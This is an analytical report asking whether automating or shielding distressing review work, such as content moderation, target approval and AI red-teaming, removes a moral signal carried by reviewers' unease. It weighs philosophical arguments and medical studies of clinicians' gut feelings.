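# Does automating distressing review work remove a moral signal that oversight depends on?

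## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Review work means examining material or a proposed action and deciding whether it is acceptable. Social media companies pay people to review posts and videos, armed forces review targets before a strike, and AI developers review the output of their own systems. Much of what reviewers see is disturbing, and some of them sense that something is wrong with the item or with the decision they are about to make. This report calls that sense unease and distinguishes it from distress, which is stronger or lasting suffering that the work causes, up to clinical symptoms.

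The claim is that reviewers' unease warns of mistakes and wrongs that the written rules miss. If so, an organisation that automates the work, or softens what its reviewers see, removes a check along with the suffering. The question is already a practical one. Automated tools made more than 97% of TikTok's video removals in the second quarter of 2026 (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*), and AI does half of Meta's content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

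### Three kinds of review work

Content moderators are the largest group. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, cite an estimate of more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide, some employed by the platforms and others by outside contractors. A typical moderator works through a queue and approves or rejects each item without dealing with the person who posted it. Lynda Ouazar, who did the job at TikTok for three years, told Elton that the queue held pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and animal abuse. Exposure varies widely. The 19 American moderators in *I've Seen Enough* (2025) spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed moderators at one company, where the most common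 answer was that they saw distressing content less than once a month, though 29% saw it daily.

Moderators usually spend 10 to 30 seconds on each item, according to Spence and DeMarco. Moderators in India assess about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), which is about 19 seconds each without breaks. Workers in Colombia and Kenya reported 7 to 12 seconds per item in Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*.

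Target approval involves more people and more steps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how American soldiers practise it with the Maven Smart System, software that supports targeting decisions. They find possible targets, identify and locate them, narrow the list to the lawful ones, rank those, assign them to firing units, and send a strike request up the chain of command. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the software draws a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video, and that the user can select it, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* summarises media reports on Israeli practice, which describe an analyst who confirms the target and a commander who then approves or rejects it.

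Accounts differ on how long it takes to review a target. American staff in one exercise reviewed and approved a sensitive target within two hours, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. In a passage carried by Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an Israeli source told the journalist Yuval Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked for killing, just long enough to check that the target was male. The Israeli military responds, in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, that analysts must examine every target independently. Probasco reports that American army leaders hope to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of twenty people split that load evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

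The third kind is red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in order to find its faults. Red-teamers may be in-house security staff, outside experts or members of the public who collect a bounty. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the tester pretends to be a malicious user, coaxes the system into a bad answer, reads it, records it and how harmful it could be, and starts again. A red-teamer therefore helps to make the disturbing material, whereas a moderator only receives it. The work comes in long sessions. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had both done it, wrote of spending "hours and hours" at it.

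### Automation and shielding

Arguments about sparing reviewers often conflate automation, in which a machine decides, with shielding, in which a person still decides but sees softened material. When Meta (2026) announced its new enforcement systems in March, it listed repetitive review of graphic content among the tasks better suited to technology, and kept people for matters such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a shielding tool for hate speech moderation that covers the name of the targeted group in grey and rewrites the insults in milder words. The moderator can click to see the original. Images are usually shielded by blurring them or turning them greyscale.

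An argument against automating review doesn't necessarily apply to shielding reviewers, or vice versa. Automation leaves no reviewer to feel uneasy, while shielding keeps one who may feel less unease, though perhaps still enough to provide a moral signal, and who can still refuse.

Review can also be mixed, with a machine sorting the material and a person seeing only what it picks out. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). That may well be true of every item the Maven software marks with a box on the screen, but it leaves open who, if anyone, looks at the items the software doesn't mark. The review of any item that no person sees is automated, however it is officially described.

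Some people who resist automation want to keep a capable person in place, and their case doesn't depend on what that person feels. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a Meta employee who called human reviewers essential for nuanced decisions. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. The claim about unease goes further, because it holds that the person's feelings are part of what makes them worth having.

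In favour of automation, Meta told reporters that its latest AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do. One Israeli soldier, quoted in London Review of Books' *Kill Lists*, put more trust in a "statistical mechanism" than in people and praised its lack of feeling: "The machine did it coldly." Steiger and colleagues note that several moderators told a reporter they would be happy for AI to take over the job. In UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, moderators' unions ask for blurring, greyscale and strict limits on exposure.

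### Wrong verdicts and wrong operations

Unease can concern a single item ("this verdict is wrong") or the whole operation ("we should not be doing this"), and one can lead to the other. Steiger and colleagues retell the case of a volunteer on a Reddit history forum whose crisis of conscience began over whether to remove certain content and ended over the forum itself, which had become a place where women were humiliated a second time.

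Every target on a military's list could be correct and the campaign still be a mistake. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. Counting errors per target would not reveal that the campaign was a mistake, so a machine that beats people at individual verdicts has replaced only the signal they gave about individual items.

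An objection to an operation doesn't have to come from the people who review its items. CSIS recounts that the company Google withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting platform, after Google employees protested. They objected to the company's part in developing military AI, and a person can hold that view without having approved any targets.

### The five conditions

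The claim holds only if five things are true, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Dana, a moderator, gets a thirty-second clip in which three teenage boys shove a fourth around a stairwell. People are laughing, and the caption calls it a prank. The rules allow staged fights, and the software suggests "leave up". In fact the beating is real and the boys filmed it to humiliate their victim, so the clip should come down.

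First, the claim requires that the reviewer feel uneasy. Dana sees the fourth boy's face in the last few seconds of the video, and something bothers her. If she watches at double speed with the sound off and feels nothing, automating her review doesn't remove a moral signal.

Second, unease has to be more common in response to wrongs than in other cases. One clip can't show this, because Dana might be just as uneasy at a harmless wrestling video, so we need to count across many clips. Suppose she watches 1,000 clips that the software would leave up, and the software is wrong about 50 of them.

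| | Software wrong | Software right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana feels uneasy | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Dana does not | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Her hit rate, the share of real problems she flags, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items she flags by mistake, is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Unease passes the test whenever the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. If she had felt uneasy at 570 of the 950 harmless clips, both rates would be 60% and her unease, however strong, would carry no information.

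Dana passes, but only 30 of her 125 alarms, or 24%, point to a real mistake, because mistakes are rare. Someone has to recheck 125 clips to catch those 30, and whether that is worth the trouble depends on how much harm a missed beating does. Dana can't solve this by trying harder, because if she speaks up at fainter doubts, she will catch more beatings but also stop more wrestling videos. Automated filters have much the same tradeoff. Park and colleagues observe that adjusting a classifier to remove harmless speech less often tends to make it miss more hate, and vice versa.

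The table counts mistaken verdicts, not horrible clips. A beheading video would upset almost anyone, but the rules already remove it, so that reaction doesn't correct a mistake. A person could react to every atrocity in the queue without helping to find the software's errors.

Third, the signal has to stay reliable during routine work. Dana's hit rate may fall from 60% in her first week to 15% in her eighth month, when the stairwell clip is the nine-hundredth of her shift. She could instead begin to flinch at everything, which would also ruin the signal by raising her false alarms.

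Fourth, unease has to lead to action. Dana needs time to replay the clip and some way to overrule the software or pass the case on. The University of Queensland reports that moderators in India often take the quickest items first, which can leave harmful posts online. Altiorem describes employers who punish workers by withholding bonuses, which can be up to 70% of a worker's pay. Under those conditions, Dana might feel as uneasy as the claim requires and still press "leave up".

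The last condition is that automation or shielding removes the signal and nothing takes its place. Suppose a program replaces Dana and catches 40 of the 50 bad clips, where she caught 30. Nothing is lost if its 40 include all of her 30, but if the ten clips it misses are all among her 30, ten beatings stay online that she would have stopped. The program's average error rate, the kind of figure Meta cites, would be the same in both cases. People can also replace the signal. If the boy's mother reports the clip and a second reviewer removes it, the check survives in another form. Shielding meets the condition only if Dana, watching in blurred grey, no longer notices the boy's face and doesn't get to the right verdict some other way.

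If any one of these conditions fails in a workplace, the claim is false there, though it might still hold in another. The same conditions apply to unease about a whole operation, but the second is much harder to check in that case because nobody has a large set of campaigns for which the right answers are known.

### Discomfort, fatigue and sympathy

"Unease" also covers, or gets confused with, states that may work differently as signals. Discomfort can change from one clip to the next, so it could in principle track what the clips contain. Fatigue builds up over a shift, so a tired reviewer feels worse at the nine-hundredth clip than at the ninth, whatever is in it. That makes fatigue a poor guide to any single verdict, though exhaustion across a whole team might still be decent evidence that the quota is wrong.

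Reviewers feel sympathy for people they can see, so the boy in the stairwell will get more of it than a stranger whose harmless post Dana deletes by mistake. A reviewer may feel very little for a person who appears on a screen as a shape in a yellow box.

Even the lasting effects of the work do not all increase together. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who encountered distressing content daily had more psychological distress and secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) than those who encountered it less often, but their general wellbeing scores did not differ significantly.

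Red-teaming complicates this further because some of the distress may come from the tester's own part in the work. Pendse and colleagues connect red-teaming with moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people commit, fail to prevent or witness acts that violate their deepest moral beliefs. They give the example of testers who adopt the outlook and coded language of white supremacists to see whether a model will write racist content. A tester who does this may feel terrible even if the model refuses every request.

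## Why might discomfort reveal a moral mistake?

A reviewer's unease may be only a reaction to ugly material, so anyone who treats it as a warning has to explain why a feeling would indicate that a decision is wrong. Philosophers have offered several explanations, and the one closest to review work is about politicians.

### Reluctance as a safeguard

Bernard Williams, in *Politics and Moral Character*, considers acts that wrong somebody even though there are good political reasons for them, such as making misleading statements, breaking promises or sacrificing a worthy person's interests to an unworthy person's. He asks what sort of person we should want in a job that involves such acts. His answer is someone who is reluctant to do them, because only people who are reluctant when the act is necessary have much chance of refraining when it isn't. He sees no point in politicians who are as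 ruthless as their rivals and merely feel worse about it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some jobs call for acts that wrong someone, and these acts are necessary on some occasions and unnecessary on others.
2. Nobody has a disposition that consists simply in telling those occasions apart. People decide partly from habits of feeling, which carry over from one occasion to the next.
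3. A habit of reluctance stops people more often when the act is unnecessary than when it is necessary.
4. Therefore, people who feel reluctant even when the act is necessary are likelier than others to refrain when it is not.

Premise 3 is the important empirical claim. Premise 2 is also about psychology, but Williams thinks any reasonable view of deliberation must accept it, and it is hard to disagree. He gives no evidence for premise 3, and it could be false. An officer's reluctance might lead her to refuse justified strikes at the same rate as unjustified ones.

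Premise 3 might be true in two ways. Suppose an officer feels the same reluctance about every strike, so she can't use it to tell which ones are wrong. If she goes ahead only when the reasons are strong enough to overcome her reluctance, she will still drop the weakly justified strikes first. Williams seems to have something like this in mind when he calls the habit "an essential obstacle against the happy acceptance of the intolerable". But this kind of obstacle is a brake rather than a signal, and a programmer could get much the same effect by raising the threshold at which the software recommends a strike.

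Williams also thinks that reluctance is the correct reaction to the necessary act, because the victims have a real complaint. If he is right, the officer's feelings vary with what she is doing to people, and a higher threshold wouldn't reproduce that. But the feelings vary with how much the act wrongs people, and an act can wrong someone without being a mistake. On Williams's account, someone who breaks a routine promise to save a drowning child has no reason for unease, and if the case were less clear, any unease would express doubt about the choice. In the political cases, there may be no doubt that the politician chose correctly, even though the choice wronged someone.

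This makes it harder to use unease to detect errors. An officer who approves a justified strike, knowing that it will also kill a neighbour, may be right to feel terrible. In a table like the one for Dana, the invented moderator, the officer's reaction would count as a false alarm because the verdict was correct. An emotion can therefore be an accurate response to the harm an act causes and still be a poor guide to whether the decision was wrong. Reviewers could reduce the confusion by saying whether they mean "we shouldn't do this" or "we should, and it's awful".

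The argument fits target approval better than content moderation. Moderators are usually upset by something another person did and filmed, whereas Williams is talking about reluctance to do something oneself. He also thinks the habit has to be shared. The members of a group decide together which hesitations anyone can usefully mention, and he recalls a politician who would dismiss a moral consideration by calling it "not a serious political argument". One uneasy officer in a team that dismissed moral concerns this way wouldn't prevent much.

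### Emotions as perceptions and as evidence

Some philosophers go further than Williams and hold that we can learn about value through our emotions. Sabine Roeser (2011), in *Moral Emotions and Intuitions*, argues that objective moral knowledge requires both intuitions and emotions. Christine Tappolet compares emotions with sense perception. A dog strikes a frightened person as dangerous much as it strikes her as brown, without her inferring the danger from premises. Hutton, in *Moral Experience*, uses "emotional intuitionism" for the general view that moral experiences consist of emotions.

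The view that discomfort can reveal a moral mistake is most attractive where a calculation leaves something out. Suppose a chemical plant would cause the same expected number of deaths at either of two sites, but the people at risk at one site had no say in the matter. Someone who feels indignant about that site has noticed a difference that the death count doesn't include. Roeser (2010), in *Intuitions, emotions and gut reactions in decisions about risks*, treats emotional responses to risk as sources of insight into which risks are morally acceptable, rather than as shortcuts prone to bias. If that is true of risk, a moderator's dislike of a clip that breaks no rule could also offer moral insight.

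The comparison with sight is imperfect, though. We ask people why they are afraid of a dog, and expect the fear to go away if the answer is bad, but we don't ask them to justify seeing the dog as brown. Roeser's version of the view can accommodate this difference, because she distinguishes emotions from spontaneous gut reactions and holds that emotions can result from reflection as well as prompt it. But that distinction limits how far her view applies here, because a moderator who has only seconds for each item has time for little more than a gut reaction. Officers who can take longer over a sensitive target are in a much better position to have the kind of emotion Roeser defends.

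A moderator's feelings about a particular case could be mistaken even if values themselves depend on human emotions, a thesis that *No Need to Get Emotional?* describes as widely shared. Similarly, a buyer can overpay even though prices depend on what buyers will pay.

Psychologists have a more modest theory, that people treat their feelings as evidence whether or not they are good evidence. Norbert Schwarz writes in *Feelings as Information* that a feeling gives valid information when it is caused by the thing being judged, but can mislead when it comes from somewhere else. The first kind is usually called integral emotion and the second incidental emotion. Dana's discomfort at the face of the boy in the stairwell is integral. If she is still upset by the previous video or an argument at breakfast, that feeling is incidental to the clip, but she may not be able to tell the difference.

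People rely on a feeling less once they attribute it to another source. In a later account of their 1983 experiment, Schwarz and Clore explain that they put people in a happy or sad mood by having them recall and describe a happy or sad event in vivid detail, then asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They also led some participants to attribute their mood to an irrelevant cause. The theory predicts that sad people will report being less satisfied with their lives unless they have something else to blame for their sadness.

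Schwarz adds that people discount a feeling in this way whether or not they have identified its source correctly. A reviewer can therefore mistake horror left over from one clip for a reaction to the next, or dismiss a sound reaction as tiredness. If the theory is right, a manager who tells moderators that feeling bad is a normal effect of the job gives them a reason to ignore their unease, even when it is justified. Telling them this may still be kind. Schwarz also holds that what people conclude from a feeling depends on the question they are trying to answer. The same discomfort could lead Dana to think that the clip breaks the rules, that the rules are bad, or that she should look for another job.

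A "valid" feeling is not necessarily morally correct, however. The item causes an integral feeling, but the feeling may be a response to something in the item that has no moral importance. If Dana recoils from a clip because the person in it has a facial disfigurement, her reaction is prejudiced even though it meets Schwarz's requirements for an integral feeling.

### Kass and Nussbaum on disgust

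The best-known defence of trusting such reactions is *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), which Leon Kass wrote about cloning soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. He concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. But in crucial cases, he says, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which we can't fully articulate through reason. His examples are father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He doubts that anyone can give an argument adequate to the horror of these acts, but he denies that this makes the horror suspect. He concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, so the burden of argument falls on people who want to dismiss it.

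Kass claims that people can sense a wrong before anyone has put it into words. That appeals to a reviewer because written rules cover only what someone has already described.

Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, replies that most of the acts on Kass's list harm someone who didn't consent, so we can condemn them without relying on disgust. She then notes that people have also been disgusted by Jews, mixed-race couples, James Joyce's novels and people with mental disabilities who appear in public. It would be monstrous for Kass to say that disgust was a good guide in all these cases. If he says that it was sometimes a bad guide, he needs a criterion for when to trust it, and he doesn't provide one.

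Nussbaum argues that people often feel no disgust at real wrongs, as well as feeling it at things that aren't wrong. Against Lord Devlin, an English judge who had defended disgust as a basis for law, she points out that racism and sexism have often disgusted nobody, and that greed and sharp business practice can even win admiration. She traces disgust's errors to its central idea, contamination. Disgust spreads to whatever resembles or has touched a contaminant, so people refuse fudge shaped like dog faeces even though they know it is fudge. When disgust spreads to people in the same way, a dominant group comes to regard others as slimy, smelly or diseased, regardless of what they have done.

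She is a little unfair to Kass when she writes that he wants a ban on cloning without further reflection or argument. He says the wisdom of repugnance can partly be put into words, and he spends much of his article on arguments about the clone's consent and identity and about turning procreation into manufacture. He could therefore accept that disgust is fallible and answer that we use argument to sort the good cases from the bad. But then we settle the matter by argument, and use repugnance only to decide where to start looking.

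That is a serious concession for Kass, who wants repugnance to shift the burden of proof. It matters much less for the claim about reviewers, which requires only that unease should lead to a second look. Unease that is sometimes mistaken is still useful if somebody checks the case before acting on it.

Nussbaum's objection still matters because the false alarms she describes are not random. Suppose that a tenth of the 950 harmless clips in Dana's queue show disabled people, and that these 95 clips account for 48 of her 95 false alarms. Her false-alarm rate is then about 51% for the clips that show disabled people and 5.5% for the rest, but an employer who looked only at the overall rate, which is still 10%, would miss this difference. If a flag delays a post, the users whom people have always recoiled from most easily will wait longest.

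### Anger, guilt and sympathy

Nussbaum rejects some emotions, but in *Discussing Disgust*, an interview in Reason, she describes anger at wrongdoing, fear for our safety and compassion as essential to law. So it matters which emotion an uneasy reviewer is feeling.

Nussbaum lists many ways that anger can be mistaken. The harm may not have happened, someone else may have caused it, or it may have been done in self-defence. The angry person may care too much about something trivial, as Seneca did when a host gave him a poor seat at dinner. People also often fail to get angry about wrongs to those who live far away or are different from themselves, and most of the people who practised slavery saw nothing wrong with it. It would be hard to show from this list that anger is more accurate than disgust.

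Other people can check anger in a way they can't check disgust, because anger contains the thought that somebody has wrongfully done harm. A colleague can ask who did it, what the harm was and why it was wrongful. Nussbaum imagines trying to persuade someone who isn't disgusted by bats that bats are disgusting. One could describe the wet mouth and the rodent-like body, but if these leave the other person unmoved, there is nothing more to say. Suppose Dana flags the stairwell clip and writes "he didn't agree to this". A second reviewer can look for signs of whether the boy agreed. If Dana writes "this is gross" instead, the second reviewer can only report whether he finds it gross too.

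Nussbaum also thinks anger and disgust tend to produce different behaviour. When American politics disgusts her, she daydreams about moving to Finland, whereas anger at the same politicians inclines her to protest. If reviewers are similar, a disgusted one will skip the item or leave the job, and an angry one will appeal the verdict, which is the only one of these responses that helps the person in the clip. *Empathy Anger and Richness of Life* (2017), however, cites Owen Flanagan, who recommends trying to eliminate anger because it does more harm than good. His argument is mainly about the harms of living with anger, and someone could accept it and still think that anger often responds to real wrongs.

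Guilt contains the thought "I am doing something wrong", which others can also check. It is more useful to an officer who approves a strike than to a moderator who judges what strangers have done. Some philosophers value guilt as evidence about the person who feels it. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, quotes Michael Walzer's view that a politician's guilt is evidence that he is good enough for politics. But guilt is prone to the confusion Williams identified, since a person can rightly feel it about a correct decision. A red-teamer's guilt about her own prompts is likewise weak evidence that the system has done anything wrong.

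The psychologist Paul Bloom criticizes emotional empathy, which he defines as putting yourself in another person's shoes and feeling her pain, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*. In *Is empathy overrated?*, Bloom (2017) compares it to a spotlight with a narrow beam that lights up only what we point it at. We feel most for people who are close to us, similar to us or attractive, and we can't feel for more than one or two people at a time. In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. More schoolchildren were murdered in Chicago that year, but Bloom, a white professor and father from Connecticut, had never thought about them until he looked up the figure.

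Empathy is a worse guide when one person's visible suffering must be weighed against harm to many people nobody can identify. Bloom imagines an eight-year-old girl who becomes very ill from a faulty vaccine, in a case where stopping the vaccination programme would cause a dozen other children to die. We can watch the girl suffer, but nobody knows which children would die, so empathy favours stopping the programme. His real-life example is Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who raped a woman while on leave from prison in Massachusetts in 1987. The public blamed the scheme that had let him out. A report at the time found that reoffending had fallen since the scheme began, but nobody could feel for the people it had saved from attack because nobody could identify them.

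This fault differs from the one Nussbaum finds in disgust. The people we sympathise with are usually suffering, as the sick girl is, so sympathy is often right about the person it focuses on, but it leaves out everyone else. In content moderation, that would mean missing harms with no visible victim. Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), a talk by Bloom, gives the examples of cheating on one's taxes and contributing to climate change. A post that gives the wrong date for an election might deprive thousands of people of their vote without causing a moderator any discomfort.

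Bloom wants us to rely on self-control, intelligence and a more diffuse compassion rather than empathy, though he grants that empathy sometimes does good. Peterson, in *Empathy as Virtue versus Empathy as Fixed Trait*, objects that Bloom sometimes treats empathy as fixed, when recent studies suggest that it responds to learning and circumstances. If so, training might help people empathize more widely. Bloom's examples are also choices between policies, which require adding up all the effects, and sympathy is a bad way to do that. A moderator who notices that a boy is frightened is doing something simpler. She would have missed the election post, which is a reason to have another check for such posts.

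The objections to disgust apply only partly to sympathy and anger. Like disgust, sympathy can be partial and anger can be mistaken, but a reviewer who feels either can usually point to a harm or a victim. An organisation that wants to use unease would do well to ask reviewers to identify that harm or victim. It would miss some justified unease this way, because Kass may be right that such unease can be hard to put into words.

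### Bearing the weight of a decision

Everything so far concerns whether feelings help people decide correctly. Christine Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that something is lost when a machine makes a grave decision, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. She means decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as a judge's sentence or a doctor's choice of treatment.

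Susienka's argument depends on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. We may admire a surgeon for her skill, but we owe recognition respect to a bad surgeon too, and to a defendant in court. According to Susienka, a judge who is about to send a defendant to prison for life can show him this respect only by bearing the moral weight of the sentence. That involves endorsing the sentence as her own judgement about this particular person and being aware of what it will do to his life. Susienka writes that such a decision "ought not leave us cold".

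Susienka argues that an AI system can't do this because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability. She thinks having a judge read out the system's recommendation isn't enough either, since reporting a conclusion isn't the same as endorsing it. She doubts that giving a person the power to override the machine would help, because psychological and institutional pressure would make people reluctant to use it. Even if a machine treats everybody alike, she argues, that doesn't amount to being recognised by another person as an equal.

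The hardest objection to answer is made on behalf of the person being judged. He can't see into the judge's mind, and it is unclear what he gains from her inner struggle if the sentence would have been the same without it. A defendant from a group that courts have long treated unfairly may prefer a machine, and it would be odd to refuse him in the name of his own dignity. If the machine were more accurate than the judge, insisting on a human decision would send some people to prison by mistake so that others could be properly recognised.

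Part of this objection can be answered, because people care about things they can't detect. A widow who learns that a machine wrote her friend's letter of condolence may feel cheated, even if every word was apt and she would never otherwise have known. People can owe each other a certain state of mind. But the objection about accuracy remains, and Susienka largely accepts it. She allows that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and she doesn't want to prevent people from having AI judges if they prefer them. She identifies a real drawback of automation but doesn't show that it always outweighs the benefits.

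Susienka's argument also fits review work awkwardly. She treats autonomous weapons as a separate case, and a moderator usually has no relationship with the person who made the post. Moderators work so fast that they can hardly bear the weight of each item in her sense, so on her account much human review already lacks what she says a machine would remove. Her argument applies more naturally to a person who hears an appeal from someone who has lost an account their livelihood depends on.

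Susienka's claim about respect and the claim about error detection could each be true without the other. Suppose a program gives the same verdict as Dana on all 1,000 clips. It catches every beating she would have caught, so no signal is lost. But if Dana owed the people in those clips her own judgement, they no longer get it. Now suppose Dana stays and marks the clips that make her uneasy, and a program uses her marks to make the final decision. The signal is still there, but nobody bears the weight of the decision. Counting hits and false alarms therefore can't confirm or refute Susienka's claim, and her argument gives no reason to expect a machine to make more mistakes.

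One part of her article does concern mistakes, though these are mistakes in the law itself. She argues that people who apply a law to particular cases, and are troubled by doing so, will keep asking whether the law and its punishments are right. A machine could pass the same sentences as a judge under an unjust law, but replacing the judge might remove the person who would have started objecting to it. This unease is about the whole operation, and it does good only if judges or reviewers actually feel it and speak up.

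## Do people who feel uneasy judge more accurately?

Medicine offers the best test of whether people feel uneasy more often about real problems than about harmless cases. A doctor can record any unease before results come back, and the hospital usually knows within days whether the patient was seriously ill. Moderators rarely find out so clearly whether their verdicts were right.

A feeling that changes people's verdicts may help them tell real problems from harmless cases more reliably, or it may only make them condemn more of both.

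### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues analysed 3,890 consultations in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether they had an intuitive feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. The doctor also recorded separately whether the child's history and examination suggested a serious illness. Later, 21 of the children went into hospital with a serious infection, usually pneumonia. A panel that didn't know what the doctors had felt decided which cases counted.

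The doctors had a gut feeling for 13 of those 21 children (a hit rate of 62%) and for 107 of the other 3,869 (a false-alarm rate of 2.8%). They were about 22 times as likely to feel uneasy about a seriously infected child as about any other. But only 11% of their gut feelings were right, because serious infections are rare.

The children whose examination had reassured the doctor are more relevant to review work, since a gut feeling about one of them resembles a moderator's doubt about an item that the software would leave up. Of these 3,369 children, six had a serious infection. The doctors felt uneasy about two of the six and about 44 of the others, a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. That is an impressive result, but it rests on two children, and the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 4% to 100%.

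The odds that a doctor would have a gut feeling despite a reassuring examination were 36 times as high when a parent was worried that this illness was different from earlier ones. So the doctors were responding to a real cue that a standard examination leaves out. But once researchers have identified such a cue, a clinic can add it to the checklist, which makes the doctor's feeling less necessary.

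A larger study was less favourable. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed 8,394 children in England who had a cough and a respiratory infection. For 20% of them, clinicians reported a gut feeling. Of those children, 1.8% were admitted to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest. But after the researchers accounted for other predictors, such as age and wheezing, the odds of admission were only 1.11 times as high for children who had aroused a gut feeling, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.89. The clinicians were mostly uneasy about children who were visibly ill, and their unease added little to what they had already recorded.

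These clinicians may have used "gut feeling" too loosely, so Turnbull and colleagues also looked at the 3% of children about whom the clinician had a gut feeling despite rating the illness as mild, which is close to the Belgian definition. They found no link with admission in this group either, though the estimate was very imprecise.

Treatment could have made some correct feelings look mistaken. The clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they felt uneasy about and 26% of the others. If the drugs kept some of those children out of hospital, the study counted justified alarms as false ones. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that this happened much, because other research suggests that antibiotics don't prevent admissions for these infections. The same problem will arise wherever people act on their unease. If an officer stops a strike because she feels uneasy, for example, there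 will be no outcome to show that she was right.

In a Riga emergency department, Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues studied 162 feverish children, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection (*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, 2019). The clinicians had a gut feeling about 23 of the 46, but in 21 of those cases they had also noted a recognised warning sign such as drowsiness or shortness of breath. The table gives the rates from all three studies (those for England are calculated from the published counts).

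| Study | Children with the outcome | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, all children | 21 | 62% | 2.8% |
| The same study, reassuring examination | 6 | 33% | 1.3% |
| Turnbull and colleagues | 78 | 38% | 20% |
| Urbane and colleagues | 46 | 50% | 16% |

The hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate in every row, so gut feeling did better than chance. There is much less evidence that it adds anything to a careful examination.

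### Nurses' worry and the CONCERN trial

Hospital nurses see the same patients for hours at a time, and their worry seems to be informative. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four wards to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and to update the score if their worry changed. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Reviewers who didn't know the scores judged 77% of these to be real.

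That 77% is the share of alarms that were right, not a hit rate. The nurses reported an overall judgement, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues say they can't tell how much of it came from intuition rather than conscious analysis. The scores also predicted transfers to intensive care very well, but a worried nurse usually called a doctor or other senior clinician, so some patients may have been transferred partly because of her worry.

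*Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* reports that when nurses called an emergency team on worry alone, the patient was 57% less likely to go to intensive care than after other calls. This result is hard to interpret because the nurses may have caught the problem early or there may have been no problem.

The CONCERN trial is stronger evidence because it was randomised. CONCERN is software that estimates every hour how likely a hospital patient is to deteriorate. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it uses nurses' records, including how often and when they assess each patient. A nurse who notices that a patient looks pale or slightly confused tends to check on them more often, and the software detects the extra checks.

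CONCERN measures nurses' behaviour rather than their emotions. A nurse may check a patient more often because she feels uneasy, but also because a doctor told her to or because the patient is obviously very ill. The software cannot distinguish these reasons, and it could work just as well if nurses felt nothing.

The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use CONCERN or continue as usual. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 admissions. Columbia reports that patients in the CONCERN units were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, as one would expect if staff were responding to warnings.

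Nurses in the comparison units presumably worried just as much, but their colleagues didn't get a score based on what those nurses had been doing. The trial therefore suggests that nurses' behaviour contained useful information that hospitals had been neglecting. It is as relevant to whether unease leads to action as to whether unease is accurate. However, the trial doesn't isolate the value of the nurses' records. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* that training and the design of the display may also have contributed.

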